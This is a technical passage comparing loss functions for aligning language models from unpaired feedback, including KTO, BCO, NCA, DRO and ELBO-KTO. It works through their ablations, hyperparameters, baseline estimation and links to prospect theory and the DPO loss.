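| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

The concave version lost 11.0 points on GSM8K, 9.4 on BBH, and most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 11-point drop is probably real and the 6-point drop without a reference model may not be. On TydiQA, contrary to the general pattern, standard KTO scored lowest of all five, 5.1 points below the model it started from.

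When a straight line replaced the logistic curve, the BBH score collapsed but the others did not, and the model still beat its starting point on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. BBH counts only exact matches, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. A gradient that never fades could cause this, because it would keep lowering the probability of undesirable answers indefinitely. The power function from prospect theory also has a slope that barely fades, so it is more like the straight line than the logistic curve. The published ablations do not include the power function, so it is unknown whether a version of KTO more faithful to prospect theory would work.

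Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, made a similar comparison for a model that generates images. Such a model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, so they applied the value function to each step instead of to the finished image. They trained Stable Diffusion v1-5 on 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images and tried concave, convex and logistic value functions. The logistic function, the only one of the three that flattens in both directions, worked best.

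These results fit the noise argument at least as well as they fit the psychological one. The labels in both experiments came from comparisons. Li and colleagues labelled an image desirable if anyone had preferred it to another, and undesirable otherwise. Splitting UltraFeedback pairs labels the less preferred response in each pair undesirable, even when it is good. A loss that drops the examples it cannot fit has an advantage on such data, and the curves could rank differently with careful absolute labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report tuning the settings separately for the concave function or the straight line, which may also have favoured the standard version.

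The version without a reference model assumes that the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The distance from the baseline then reduces to the answer's log-probability minus the average log-probability of the policy's own answers. (The paper subtracts the entropy here, but entropy is minus that average, so the sign should be a plus.) This version saves the memory that a second model would take up, but it is more sensitive to its settings. Changing λ_D from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered its scores on both GSM8K and BBH by several points. Users can also save the memory without changing the loss, because Hugging Face and *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library released with KTO, both let them compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training and then discard the model.

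### β, learning rate and batch size

In DPO, β comes from the penalty on drifting away from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues added it to KTO explicitly to control how quickly the value levels off. The weight λβσ(1 − σ) peaks at λβ/4 and falls to half its peak at a distance of 1.76/β nats from the baseline, which is about 176 nats for β = 0.01, 18 for β = 0.1 and 3.5 for β = 0.5. A larger β therefore makes the push stronger near the baseline but makes it fade over a shorter distance, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

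Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a β of 0.1 works well in most cases. They recommend 0.01 to 0.10 for a model that has had SFT on the same data, and 0.10 to 0.50 if the reference model is already very good. For Llama-3 8B, they settled on 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 without it, and they used 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version. No single value was best on every test. On Zephyr, β = 0.01 gave 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BBH, while β = 0.5 gave 45.0 and 51.8.

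The learning rate matters more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5e-6 with the AdamW optimizer, and found that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. They attribute the difference to log-ratios measured against the baseline, which tend to be much smaller in KTO. In most of their own experiments, however, they used DPO's default rate and the RMSProp optimizer to keep the comparison fair.

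Hugging Face's default learning rate is 1e-6, a fifth of what the paper recommends, and its guide advises against exceeding that for most models when β = 0.1. It also advises lowering the rate along with β, probably because examples keep pushing the policy over a wider range when β is small, so less restrains a policy that is changing quickly. The example run in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, however, uses 5e-6 with the same β of 0.1. To choose between these rates, users can watch the implied rewards during training. If the rate is too high, rewards fall for both desirable and undesirable answers. In a healthy run, they fall only for undesirable answers and rise or stay level for desirable ones.

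Batch size matters because the software estimates z0 from the examples it processes together, and it needs at least two examples to form a mismatched pair. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step and 16 to 128 per update, and warns that very small steps give a poor estimate even when they add up to a large update. The KTO paper gives a range of 8 to 128, and its experiments used 32.

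### How closely the loss follows prospect theory

KTO has no loss aversion at its default weights, although descriptions of it often start from loss aversion. The defaults are equal, and with equal weights the gradient formula gives equally strong gradients for a good and a bad answer at the same distance from the baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from loss aversion that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but lists both default weights as 1.0. Hugging Face likewise writes that KTO weights the two kinds of example asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion, but sets both weights to 1 by default.

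Default KTO also fails a formal test of loss aversion. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, restate Kahneman and Tversky's condition that a loss-averse person turns down every even bet around the reference point, so the values of winning and losing the same amount must add up to less than zero. If we shift the logistic function so that its value at the baseline is zero, being 4 nats above the baseline is worth 0.099 and being 4 nats below is worth −0.099. The values cancel at every distance, so default KTO is indifferent to even bets.

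Developers can change the weights, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, whereas human loss aversion would favor giving undesirable examples more. They assume that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, with exceptions for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In one run on Zephyr, they gave undesirable examples twice the weight of desirable ones, which is close to human loss aversion. BBH fell from 52.6 to 30.5 and GSM8K from 53.5 to 47.0. Doubling the weight on desirable examples instead also lowered both scores, though BBH fell only to 45.3.

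KTO also applies its weights differently from prospect theory, where λ applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, λ_U applies to any answer labeled undesirable, whatever its log-ratio. The two rules would coincide if every desirable answer were above the baseline and every undesirable one below it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues assume will be true by the end of training. Before then, a desirable answer can easily be below the baseline, but λ_D stays the same when it is. They suggest that a later method might raise λ_D in that case.

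KTO keeps two features of prospect theory, a reference point and a curve that bends in opposite directions on either side of it. It applies both to the log-ratio, which users never see. The case for the loss is therefore based on the ablations and the gradient, and doesn't depend on the theory's findings about how people gamble.

Ethayarajh and colleagues make weaker claims about the psychology behind KTO than some descriptions of the method do. They chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which is designed around a machine's limits, and they say that no simple loss could take full account of human behaviour. They call a value function for monetary gambles "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text. They leave to future work which value functions and reference points would describe those judgments better, and how much these vary between people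 and topics. They also want human-aware losses tested in deployed systems with real users.

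## Alignment as binary classification

KTO's loss levels off for answers whose labels the policy fits badly. The ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier, such as a spam filter, keeps growing instead. Jung and colleagues use this ordinary loss in Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). They take an answer's implied reward, subtract a baseline δ, and treat the result as a classifier's score:

probability that the answer is good = σ(β · r(x,y) − δ)

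There is no separate classifier. The score comes from the policy's own probabilities, so the classifier improves only when desirable answers become likelier, relative to the reference model, or undesirable ones less likely. The loss on each example is the binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

desirable: −log σ(β · r(x,y) − δ)

undesirable: −log σ(δ − β · r(x,y))

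With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, a desirable answer with a log-ratio of 6 nats has a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. If its log-ratio were −38 nats, its score would be −4 and its loss 4.02. KTO's losses at the same two scores are 0.40 and 0.98.

Except for its baseline, BCO's loss is the concave version of KTO that did worse than the standard version in the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues. BCO therefore needs another justification, and Jung and colleagues offer a mathematical link to DPO.

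### Why the classifier loss bounds the DPO loss

Take one pair, and write a for the implied reward of the preferred answer and b for minus the implied reward of the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(a + b). Now split the pair into two labelled answers and set δ to zero. The classifier loss on the two answers together is −log σ(a) − log σ(b). Because −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)), we can multiply out:

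−log σ(a) − log σ(b) = log[(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b))]

= log[1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)]

The DPO loss, written the same way, is log[1 + e^(−(a+b))]. The classifier loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always larger. The same is true of the losses averaged over many pairs. At the first training step, when all implied rewards are zero, the classifier loss is 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.69.

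The classifier loss is a sum of one term for each answer, so a developer can compute it without knowing which answers belong together. The theorem still compares it with a loss on pairs. In a log with one answer per prompt, the bound can only concern pairs that somebody might have collected, and it carries over only if desirable and undesirable answers come from the same mix of prompts. (BCO's prompt reweighting addresses the case where they don't.)

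### The shift that tightens the bound

Subtracting the same δ from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, and therefore the DPO loss too. The classifier loss does change. Its two extra terms become:

e^(δ − a) + e^(−δ − b)

Their product is e^(−(a+b)), which doesn't contain δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best δ satisfies δ − a = −δ − b. That gives δ = (a − b)/2, the midpoint of the two implied rewards.

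Suppose training has lowered the implied reward of the preferred answer in a pair to −1 and that of the rejected answer to −3. The DPO loss is 0.13. With δ = 0, the classifier loss is 1.36, almost all of it from the preferred answer, whose reward is on the wrong side of zero. With δ = −2, both rewards are one unit on the correct side of δ, and the loss drops to 0.63.

Without pairs, nobody can compute a midpoint for each prompt. Jung and colleagues use one value for all the data:

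δ = ½ · (mean implied reward of desirable answers + mean implied reward of undesirable answers)

They smooth it with a moving average over training steps. Using the midpoint of the two classes' mean rewards as δ goes slightly beyond the theorem. The single δ that minimizes the average of the extra terms depends on averages of exponentials, which give extreme rewards more influence than an ordinary mean does. This δ equals the midpoint if, for example, the rewards in both classes are normally distributed with the same variance. If the undesirable rewards are more spread out, the best δ is somewhat higher than the midpoint.

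### Where the bound and the DPO loss part ways

A classifier loss near zero guarantees a DPO loss near zero, but at higher values the two losses can rank policies differently. For example, one policy might give the chosen and rejected answers implied rewards of 1 and −1, while another gives them 7 and 3. The second policy has the lower DPO loss, 0.02 against 0.13, because its margin is larger. However, its unshifted classifier loss is higher, 3.05 against 0.63, because a reward of 3 means the rejected answer is misclassified with high confidence. Jung and colleagues list this gap between bound and objective as a limitation and call for more work on its practical effect.

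The classifier loss thus constrains the level of each reward as well as the margin between them, which may be an advantage. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy can satisfy the DPO loss just by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, and proposes a modified loss that prevents this. *BPO* (2025) replaces the DPO margin with the smaller of a and b, so the loss gets close to zero only if the preferred answer's reward is well above zero and the rejected answer's is well below. With the logistic loss, this modification of DPO is close to the unshifted classifier loss, which is always between one and two times −log σ(min(a, b)).

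Adding δ relaxes the constraint. If every reward falls by 5, the midpoint also falls by 5 and the loss stays the same, so BCO, like DPO, does not penalize a general decline. Differences in reward level between prompts still affect BCO's loss. Suppose one pair has rewards of 3 and 1 and another has −1 and −3. Both pairs have a margin of 2 and a DPO loss of 0.13. Their shared midpoint is zero, so one answer in each pair falls on the wrong side, and the classifier loss is 1.36 per pair. With a separate midpoint for each pair, it would be 0.63.

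### What the shift does in training

Jung and colleagues tested the loss with and without the shift on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback or Capybara, then split the pairs into labelled answers and trained with β = 0.1. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set, and averaged each win rate over three runs.

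Cross-entropy with δ = 0 beat the SFT model in every case but did worse than DPO. The shift improved the results notably, and BCO performed as well as DPO in most settings. On UltraFeedback, BCO scored higher than DPO for the two larger models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The shift also let the policy move further from the reference model. Cross-entropy with δ = 0 settled at a small divergence, while BCO reached about the same divergence as DPO. This fits the algebra, because a baseline fixed at zero holds the average reward near zero. Jung and colleagues estimated the divergence from the average log-ratio on the training answers. This estimate is accurate only if those answers resemble the reference model's own output, and the rejected answers may not, because the reference model had been fine-tuned only on the preferred ones.

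Response length complicates the comparison. The table shows the average number of tokens in the answers of the two 3-billion-parameter models.

| Model and dataset | Cross-entropy, δ = 0 | BCO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 283 | 333 | 326 | 298 |
| Llama, Capybara | 324 | 417 | 387 | 323 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 310 | 337 | 325 | 317 |
| Qwen, Capybara | 331 | 398 | 375 | 345 |

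The shift made answers 9% to 29% longer, and Jung and colleagues observe that length correlated with performance across methods. They told the judge to ignore length but did not correct the win rates for it. BCO beat KTO on a length-corrected benchmark they ran with other models, but they did not test the unshifted loss there. Some of the apparent gain from the shift may therefore come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

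BCO differs from KTO in both curve and baseline, and these experiments suggest that its advantage comes from the baseline. They do not show that cross-entropy is a better curve than KTO's. In the run that Jung and colleagues plotted, KTO's baseline collapsed to zero, so KTO differed from unshifted cross-entropy only in its curve, and the two performed similarly. In the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues, switching to the logarithmic curve clearly lowered the scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The two groups used different base models, optimizers and tests, and neither reports tuning the settings separately for each curve.

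### When one answer gets both labels

The choice of curve matters most when labels conflict. Suppose that a share p of raters approve of an answer and the rest do not, and hold the baseline fixed. Write s for σ(β · r − baseline), the classifier's probability that the answer is good, and give the two kinds of label the weights λ_D and λ_U. The average cross-entropy is:

−λ_D · p · log s − λ_U · (1 − p) · log(1 − s)

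Its derivative with respect to s is −λ_D · p / s + λ_U · (1 − p) / (1 − s). Setting this to zero gives the point where training settles:

s = λ_D · p / (λ_D · p + λ_U · (1 − p))

With equal weights, s equals p, as in the earlier example of 70% approval. The average KTO loss on the same labels is:

λ_D · p · (1 − s) + λ_U · (1 − p) · s = λ_D · p − s · [λ_D · p − λ_U · (1 − p)]

This is linear in s, so it has no minimum between 0 and 1. KTO pushes s toward 1 if the bracket is positive and toward 0 if it is negative. The bracket changes sign at an approval share of λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U), which is one half for equal weights.

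| Approval share p | λ_D | λ_U | Cross-entropy settles at | Bracket in the KTO loss | KTO pushes toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.27 | −0.79 | 0 |

For an answer that 45% of raters like, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.5 moves the cross-entropy target from 0.45 to about 0.55. Under KTO, the same change reverses the direction of the push, from toward 0 to toward 1. With λ_D at 1 and λ_U at 2.25, the median loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, KTO hardly moves an answer that 70% of raters like.

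Few answers in a real log get several ratings, but the calculation still matters because a model can't always tell similar answers apart. If users approve of seven out of ten near-identical refusals, the policy has to treat all ten much like one answer with 70% approval.

When users disagree about an answer, KTO follows the majority completely. This is right if the minority labels are misclicks, but if those users really dislike the answer, KTO discards information that cross-entropy keeps.

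Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for pairs and count it in KTO's favor. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the factor is 2.25, so if B is three times as likely as A under the reference model, it is still 1.33 times as likely under the trained policy. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A relative to B. But the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates, and DPO also moves toward A at first. It then stops because the penalty on drift limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model.

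Cross-entropy also has a finite optimal margin on the same contradictory pairs, but it is twice DPO's. When the pairs are split into single labels, A has an approval share of p and B has 1 − p, so the classifier loss is minimized at a margin of 2 · log(p / (1 − p)) between their implied rewards. For p = 0.7, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 at a margin of 0.85. At the classifier's margin of 1.69, the DPO loss is 0.677, hardly below its starting value of 0.693. So on noisy pairs, minimizing the classifier loss, which is an upper bound on the DPO loss, can lose most of the improvement in the DPO loss. Doubling β in the classifier loss would remove the overshoot in this example.

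The targets also assume that the policy can set each answer's reward freely, but the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one. Suppose β is 0.5 and two prompts each have two possible answers, a good one with 70% approval and a bad one with 30%. The reference model gives the good answer 90% of the time on the first prompt and 10% on the second. The policy can then meet the targets for both answers only if δ is −0.80 for the first prompt and 0.17 for the second, so no shared δ works for both prompts. This is the missing partition function problem again, because cross-entropy in effect treats the log-odds of approval as the true reward and uses a single δ in place of −β · log Z(x), which varies by prompt.

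### Related classifier losses

Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) introduced, also trains the implied reward as a classifier's score. For a pair, its loss is:

−log σ(β · r(x,y_w)) − ½ · log σ(−β · r(x,y_w)) − ½ · log σ(−β · r(x,y_l))

Jung and colleagues print the last two terms without the inner minus signs, which would raise the rejected answer's probability. The preferred answer appears once as good and, at half weight, once as bad. By the formula for mixed labels, its predicted probability of being good settles at 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds, which is an implied reward of log 2. NCA therefore gives the preferred answer a finite target above its starting point, whereas DPO lets the probability of generating that answer fall. In the NCA experiments, preventing that fall gave better results than DPO on complex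 reasoning tasks.

NCA needs several answers to each prompt, so it can't learn from a log of single ratings. Jung and colleagues compared it with BCO on HelpSteer2, a dataset with two scored answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 28.6% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 when trained with BCO and 25.6% with NCA. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 30.5% with BCO and 30.2% with NCA.

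Treating alignment as classification also lets researchers use existing tools for classifiers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the BCO loss to imitate one user's writing. It labels that user's texts good and other users' texts bad, but some of the other texts would suit the user just as well. The paper therefore applies a correction from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains classifiers from known positives and an unlabeled set that mixes positives and negatives. To estimate the loss on the bad texts in the unlabeled set, the method computes the loss of labelling the whole set bad, subtracts α times the loss of labelling the user's own texts bad, and divides by 1 − α, where α is the share of the set that is good. Flexible models can drive this estimate below zero by overfitting, so the method clips it at zero. The correction assumes that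 the good texts in the unlabeled set resemble the user's own. In the paper's tests on five writing tasks, the corrected method consistently outperformed its baselines, including plain BCO and KTO.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, place KTO and BCO in a single family. A divergence is a number for how different two distributions are, here those of desirable and undesirable answers. Each loss in the family, at its minimum, estimates one kind of divergence. With the baselines at zero, equal weights, and constants left out, three members look like this:

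| Method | Divergence | Loss on a desirable answer | Loss on an undesirable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | −½ · σ(β · r) | ½ · σ(β · r) |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | −log σ(β · r) | −log σ(−β · r) |
| KLDO | KL | −β · r | e^(β · r − 1) |

Haldar and colleagues added KLDO. Its push on desirable answers never weakens, and its push on undesirable answers grows exponentially with their reward.

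The density ratio is how much more often an answer occurs among desirable examples than among undesirable ones. In theory, the optimal policy for BCO and KLDO multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer by a power of this ratio. For KTO, it matters only whether the ratio is above or below one. The same two behaviors occur with mixed labels. The theory again ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to one for each prompt, so a real policy reaches the optimum only if the multiplied probabilities happen to sum to one.

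A later experiment suggests that the theoretical optimum poorly predicts what training achieves. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extended the family to rankings of five answers. An answer counts as good against those below it and bad against those above it, so the middle ranks get mixed labels. With the weights used in the paper, 61% of the third-ranked answer's weight is on the good side. In theory, the total-variation loss should push the top three answers up together and the bottom two down together, losing the order within each group, while the Jensen-Shannon loss should preserve the whole ranking.

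The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B were the opposite. In this test, total variation recovered more of the ranking than Jensen-Shannon, even though it discards information at its optimum. The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the target was 0.149 with total variation and 0.104 with Jensen-Shannon, compared with 0.031 before training. These correlations are all low, and the model is very small. The test also ranked answers by their average log-probability per token, which is not the quantity the theory describes.

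## Choosing the baseline that separates good from bad

DPO compares a preferred answer with the rejected answer to the same prompt. A single labelled answer has no paired answer, so each method for unpaired feedback needs another baseline. KTO uses an estimate of the policy's average log-ratio, and BCO uses the midpoint between the good and bad classes. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues propose, trains a second network to predict a baseline for each prompt.

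The effect of a poor baseline depends on the loss. The table shows how strongly KTO and the cross-entropy loss push on an answer's implied reward as the baseline moves from 0 to 20 nats. The answer has a log-ratio of 5 nats, β is 0.1, and both label weights are 1.

| Baseline, in nats | β · (r − baseline) | KTO, either label | Cross-entropy, desirable | Cross-entropy, undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
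| 0 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.235 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 15 | −1.0 | 0.197 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 20 | −1.5 | 0.149 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If the baseline is set too high, KTO's gradient keeps its direction and shrinks slowly at first. It is still 60% of its maximum size when the baseline is 15 nats too high. With a cross-entropy loss, the same error gives desirable examples more weight relative to undesirable ones.

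KTO can also become unbalanced once the scores of good and bad answers have separated. Suppose the good answers score 20 nats and the bad ones −20. If z0 is 0, both get a weight of 0.105. If z0 is 20, the good answers get 0.25 and the bad ones 0.018, so training mostly imitates the good answers and the bad ones have little effect.

### How KTO estimates z0

KTO's ideal baseline is the KL divergence on the prompt, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it on the assumption that people judge an answer in relation to everything the model might have written. It also has a useful algebraic property. For the optimal policy, every answer's log-ratio equals R(x,y)/β − log Z(x). The average contains the same log Z(x), so subtracting it removes the term:

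β · (r(x,y) − z0) = R(x,y) − average of R over the policy's answers to x

If z0 were computed exactly for each prompt, the partition function would cancel in KTO as it does in DPO. The average reward of the policy's answers would take the place of the rejected answer's reward.

An exact z0 is too expensive, because the policy would have to write new answers during training, one token at a time. KTO uses answers already in the batch instead:

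1. Take the examples that the software processes together and shift the answers by one place. The first prompt gets the second answer, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first.
2. Have the policy and the reference model read these mismatched pairs, and compute a log-ratio for each.
3. Average the log-ratios. If they are 3, −1, 5 and 1, the average is 2.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero, since a true KL divergence is never negative.
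5. Use the result as z0 for every example in the group, and treat it as a constant when computing gradients.

Ethayarajh and colleagues could have avoided the second step by averaging the log-ratios of the correctly matched answers, which the loss needs anyway. They decided against it because people often picked those answers as especially good or bad examples, so their log-ratios are unusually high or low. Using mismatched pairs instead requires an extra forward pass through each model. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, this raises the compute per example from the equivalent of four forward passes to six, or from three to four if the developer has computed the reference model's values in advance.

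The estimate is biased in several ways. A true KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the policy, but the estimate uses mismatched pairs, such as a tax law question with a soup recipe, that the policy would almost never produce. The log-ratio of such a pair mostly reflects whether training has made the answer more or less likely in general. If training makes undesirable answers less likely whatever the prompt, the mismatched log-ratios fall and z0 comes out too low. Clamping biases z0 upward. If the average varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 nats, replacing its negative values with zero raises its mean to about 2. At β = 0.1, an error of that size barely changes the weights in the table.

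A more basic limitation is that all prompts in the group share one z0, while the cancellation above needs a separate value for each prompt. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same partition function throughout the batch.

Ethayarajh and colleagues respond to the criticism that KTO's reference point is biased by arguing that a person's would be too. People don't see everything a model could write, and they give too much weight to answers they have recently rated, whether or not those answers would suit the prompt. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. The parallel is loose, since a training batch is usually a random draw from the dataset, not the last few answers one rater saw.

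### What the TRL library computes

Hugging Face's current documentation for TRL describes the same estimator. The trainer must read the dataset in its stored order because the software assigns each prompt its mismatched answer in advance, so developers need to shuffle a sorted dataset themselves. They should also keep two answers to the same prompt apart, or the supposedly mismatched answer may be a real answer to that prompt.

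An August 2025 copy of Hugging Face's trainer code averages the mismatched log-ratios on each device, then averages across devices, and then clamps the result at zero. With eight devices and eight examples on each, z0 is estimated from 64 pairs. Clamping after averaging across devices adds less upward bias than clamping on each device, because an average over more pairs is less noisy.

The library also has an "apo_zero_unpaired" option, which skips the KL estimate. In the 2025 code, its loss is 1 − σ(β · r) for a desirable answer and σ(β · r) for an undesirable one, which is KTO with z0 = 0. Hugging Face recommends it to users who believe their desirable answers are better than what the model writes by default. But users of standard KTO need the same belief, because it also makes every desirable answer more likely, whatever the value of z0.

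### When z0 can be zero

Ethayarajh and colleagues allow setting z0 to 0 when the reference model has already had SFT on the answers that KTO will use as desirable examples. The policy then has little left to learn from those answers. Training mainly moves probability from the undesirable answers to many others, so the policy stays close to the reference model and the estimate of z0 soon approaches zero by itself. This may explain why KTO's baseline collapsed in the run plotted by Jung and colleagues, who had first fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT or when SFT used other data.

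The KTO paper's ablation covers a case where z0 should be necessary. Zephyr-β-SFT, which had been fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, was trained with KTO on UltraFeedback, with and without z0.

| Test | Standard KTO | KTO with z0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 52.6 | 49.0 |
| TydiQA | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.7 |
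| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.5 |

Every score fell, but three of the six fell by less than half a point. The 4-point drop on GSM8K may be noise. The concave curve lowered scores by more than twice as much on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, so in this experiment the shape of the curve mattered more than the baseline. One would expect this, because the loss's gradient weight changes so slowly with z0.

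### The batch mean in diffusion language models

The baseline mattered more when researchers adapted KTO to diffusion language models. An ordinary language model can compute the exact probability of an answer in a single forward pass. A diffusion language model starts with every token of the answer masked and fills in the masks over several steps, many at a time and in no fixed order. Computing the exact probability would mean accounting for every sequence of steps that could produce the same text, which is intractable.

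In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each log-probability with an evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the true value and is easier to estimate. Their method, ELBO-KTO, hides a random selection of the answer's tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scales the sum up to the full length of the answer. If it hides 50 of an answer's 200 tokens and their log-probabilities add up to −40, the estimate is −160. ELBO-KTO averages four or eight such estimates per example, then uses the policy's average minus the reference model's in place of the log-ratio. Because this substitute is a difference between two lower bounds, it can be higher or lower than the true log-ratio.

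KTO's mismatched pairs would require more of these estimates. Jindal and colleagues avoid that by using the mean log-ratio of the batch's own, correctly matched answers, with no clamp and no gradient through it. These are the answers that Ethayarajh and colleagues kept out of their estimate. One result is that the baseline depends on the mix of labels. If good answers are at 20 nats and bad ones at −20, a balanced batch has a baseline of 0, but a batch with six good answers and two bad has a baseline of 10. With batches of eight drawn from balanced data, about 29% have a split at least that uneven. (BCO's δ does not have this problem, because it averages the two classes separately.)

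The three settings in the ablation differ in β and learning rate. A model judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

| β | Learning rate | Win rate, no baseline | Win rate, batch mean | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1e-6 | 60.63% | 65.90% | 5.27 |
| 0.2 | 1e-6 | 57.40% | 64.73% | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 5e-6 | 55.46% | 64.80% | 9.34 |

Jindal and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The first is that the batch mean cancels some of the noise from the random masks, and they prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch leaves less noise. But adding any fixed constant to the batch mean leaves the same amount of noise, so the proof doesn't justify placing the baseline at the mean rather than, say, 10 nats above it. The noise reduction is also small, because they drew the masks separately for each example. Subtracting the mean of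 eight examples then removes only an eighth of the noise variance.

Their other reason, that the baseline keeps answers on the steep part of the logistic curve, seems more important. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratios of the good answers to −20 and of the bad ones to −60. With β = 0.1 and a baseline of zero, their weights are 0.105 and 0.002. With the batch mean of −40, both are 0.105. Even an exact KL divergence could not correct for this shared decline, since it can't go below zero. In the ablation, the baseline helped least when β and the learning rate were both low, which fits this explanation because answers should then leave the steep part of the curve most slowly. The result shows that the batch mean is better than no baseline for this model, but Jindal and colleagues did not compare it with KTO's mismatched estimator, so it remains unknown whether it is better than z0.

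The best runs with LLaDA-8B-Instruct reached win rates of 65.9% on kto-mix-14k, which has about 13,500 labelled training examples, and 62.3% on UltraFeedback with its pairs split. GPT-4o-mini judged each comparison in both orders, and a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave 63.8% and 62.2%. The answers marked as good in the two test sets won 70.1% and 61.6% of the time against the same opponent. Training on UltraFeedback also raised the GSM8K score from 79.5 to 82.8 and changed scores on four other benchmarks by no more than a point.

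LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, scored 57.2% and 60.3% in the same comparison. Those pairs came from a different source, whereas ELBO-KTO learned from the training half of each dataset it was tested on. The result is therefore weak evidence that single labels work better than pairs.

### Learning a baseline for each prompt

DRO goes after the missing term directly. Its loss, in the notation used so far, is:

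L_DRO = ½ · (R(x,y) − V(x) − β · r(x,y))²

R(x,y) is the recorded feedback, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, or a finer score. V(x) is a number that a second network predicts from the prompt alone. The loss is zero when the implied reward β · r(x,y) equals R(x,y) − V(x). This is the optimal-policy equation given at the start, with V(x) in place of β · log Z(x). Unlike in KTO, the policy therefore has a finite target for each answer, and the second network learns the partition function.

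For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of R − β · r over the recorded answers to the prompt. At the first training step all log-ratios are zero, so this average is the share of thumbs-ups. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the reference model answers an easy prompt well 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If the recorded answers come from that model, the best V starts at 0.90 for the easy prompt and 0.10 for the hard one, and reaches the correct values of 0.95 and 0.25 once the policy is optimal.

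Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and β · log Z(x) are the only pair that minimises the loss, provided that the data cover every answer the reference model could give, which no real log does. With one recorded answer per prompt, the loss can be zero even if the policy has learned nothing, because V(x) can reproduce each label while the policy stays the same as the reference model. The method therefore relies on the network that computes V(x) to estimate from similar prompts how well an answer is likely to do, rather than memorise each prompt's label. The policy can then learn from the difference between the label and that estimate.

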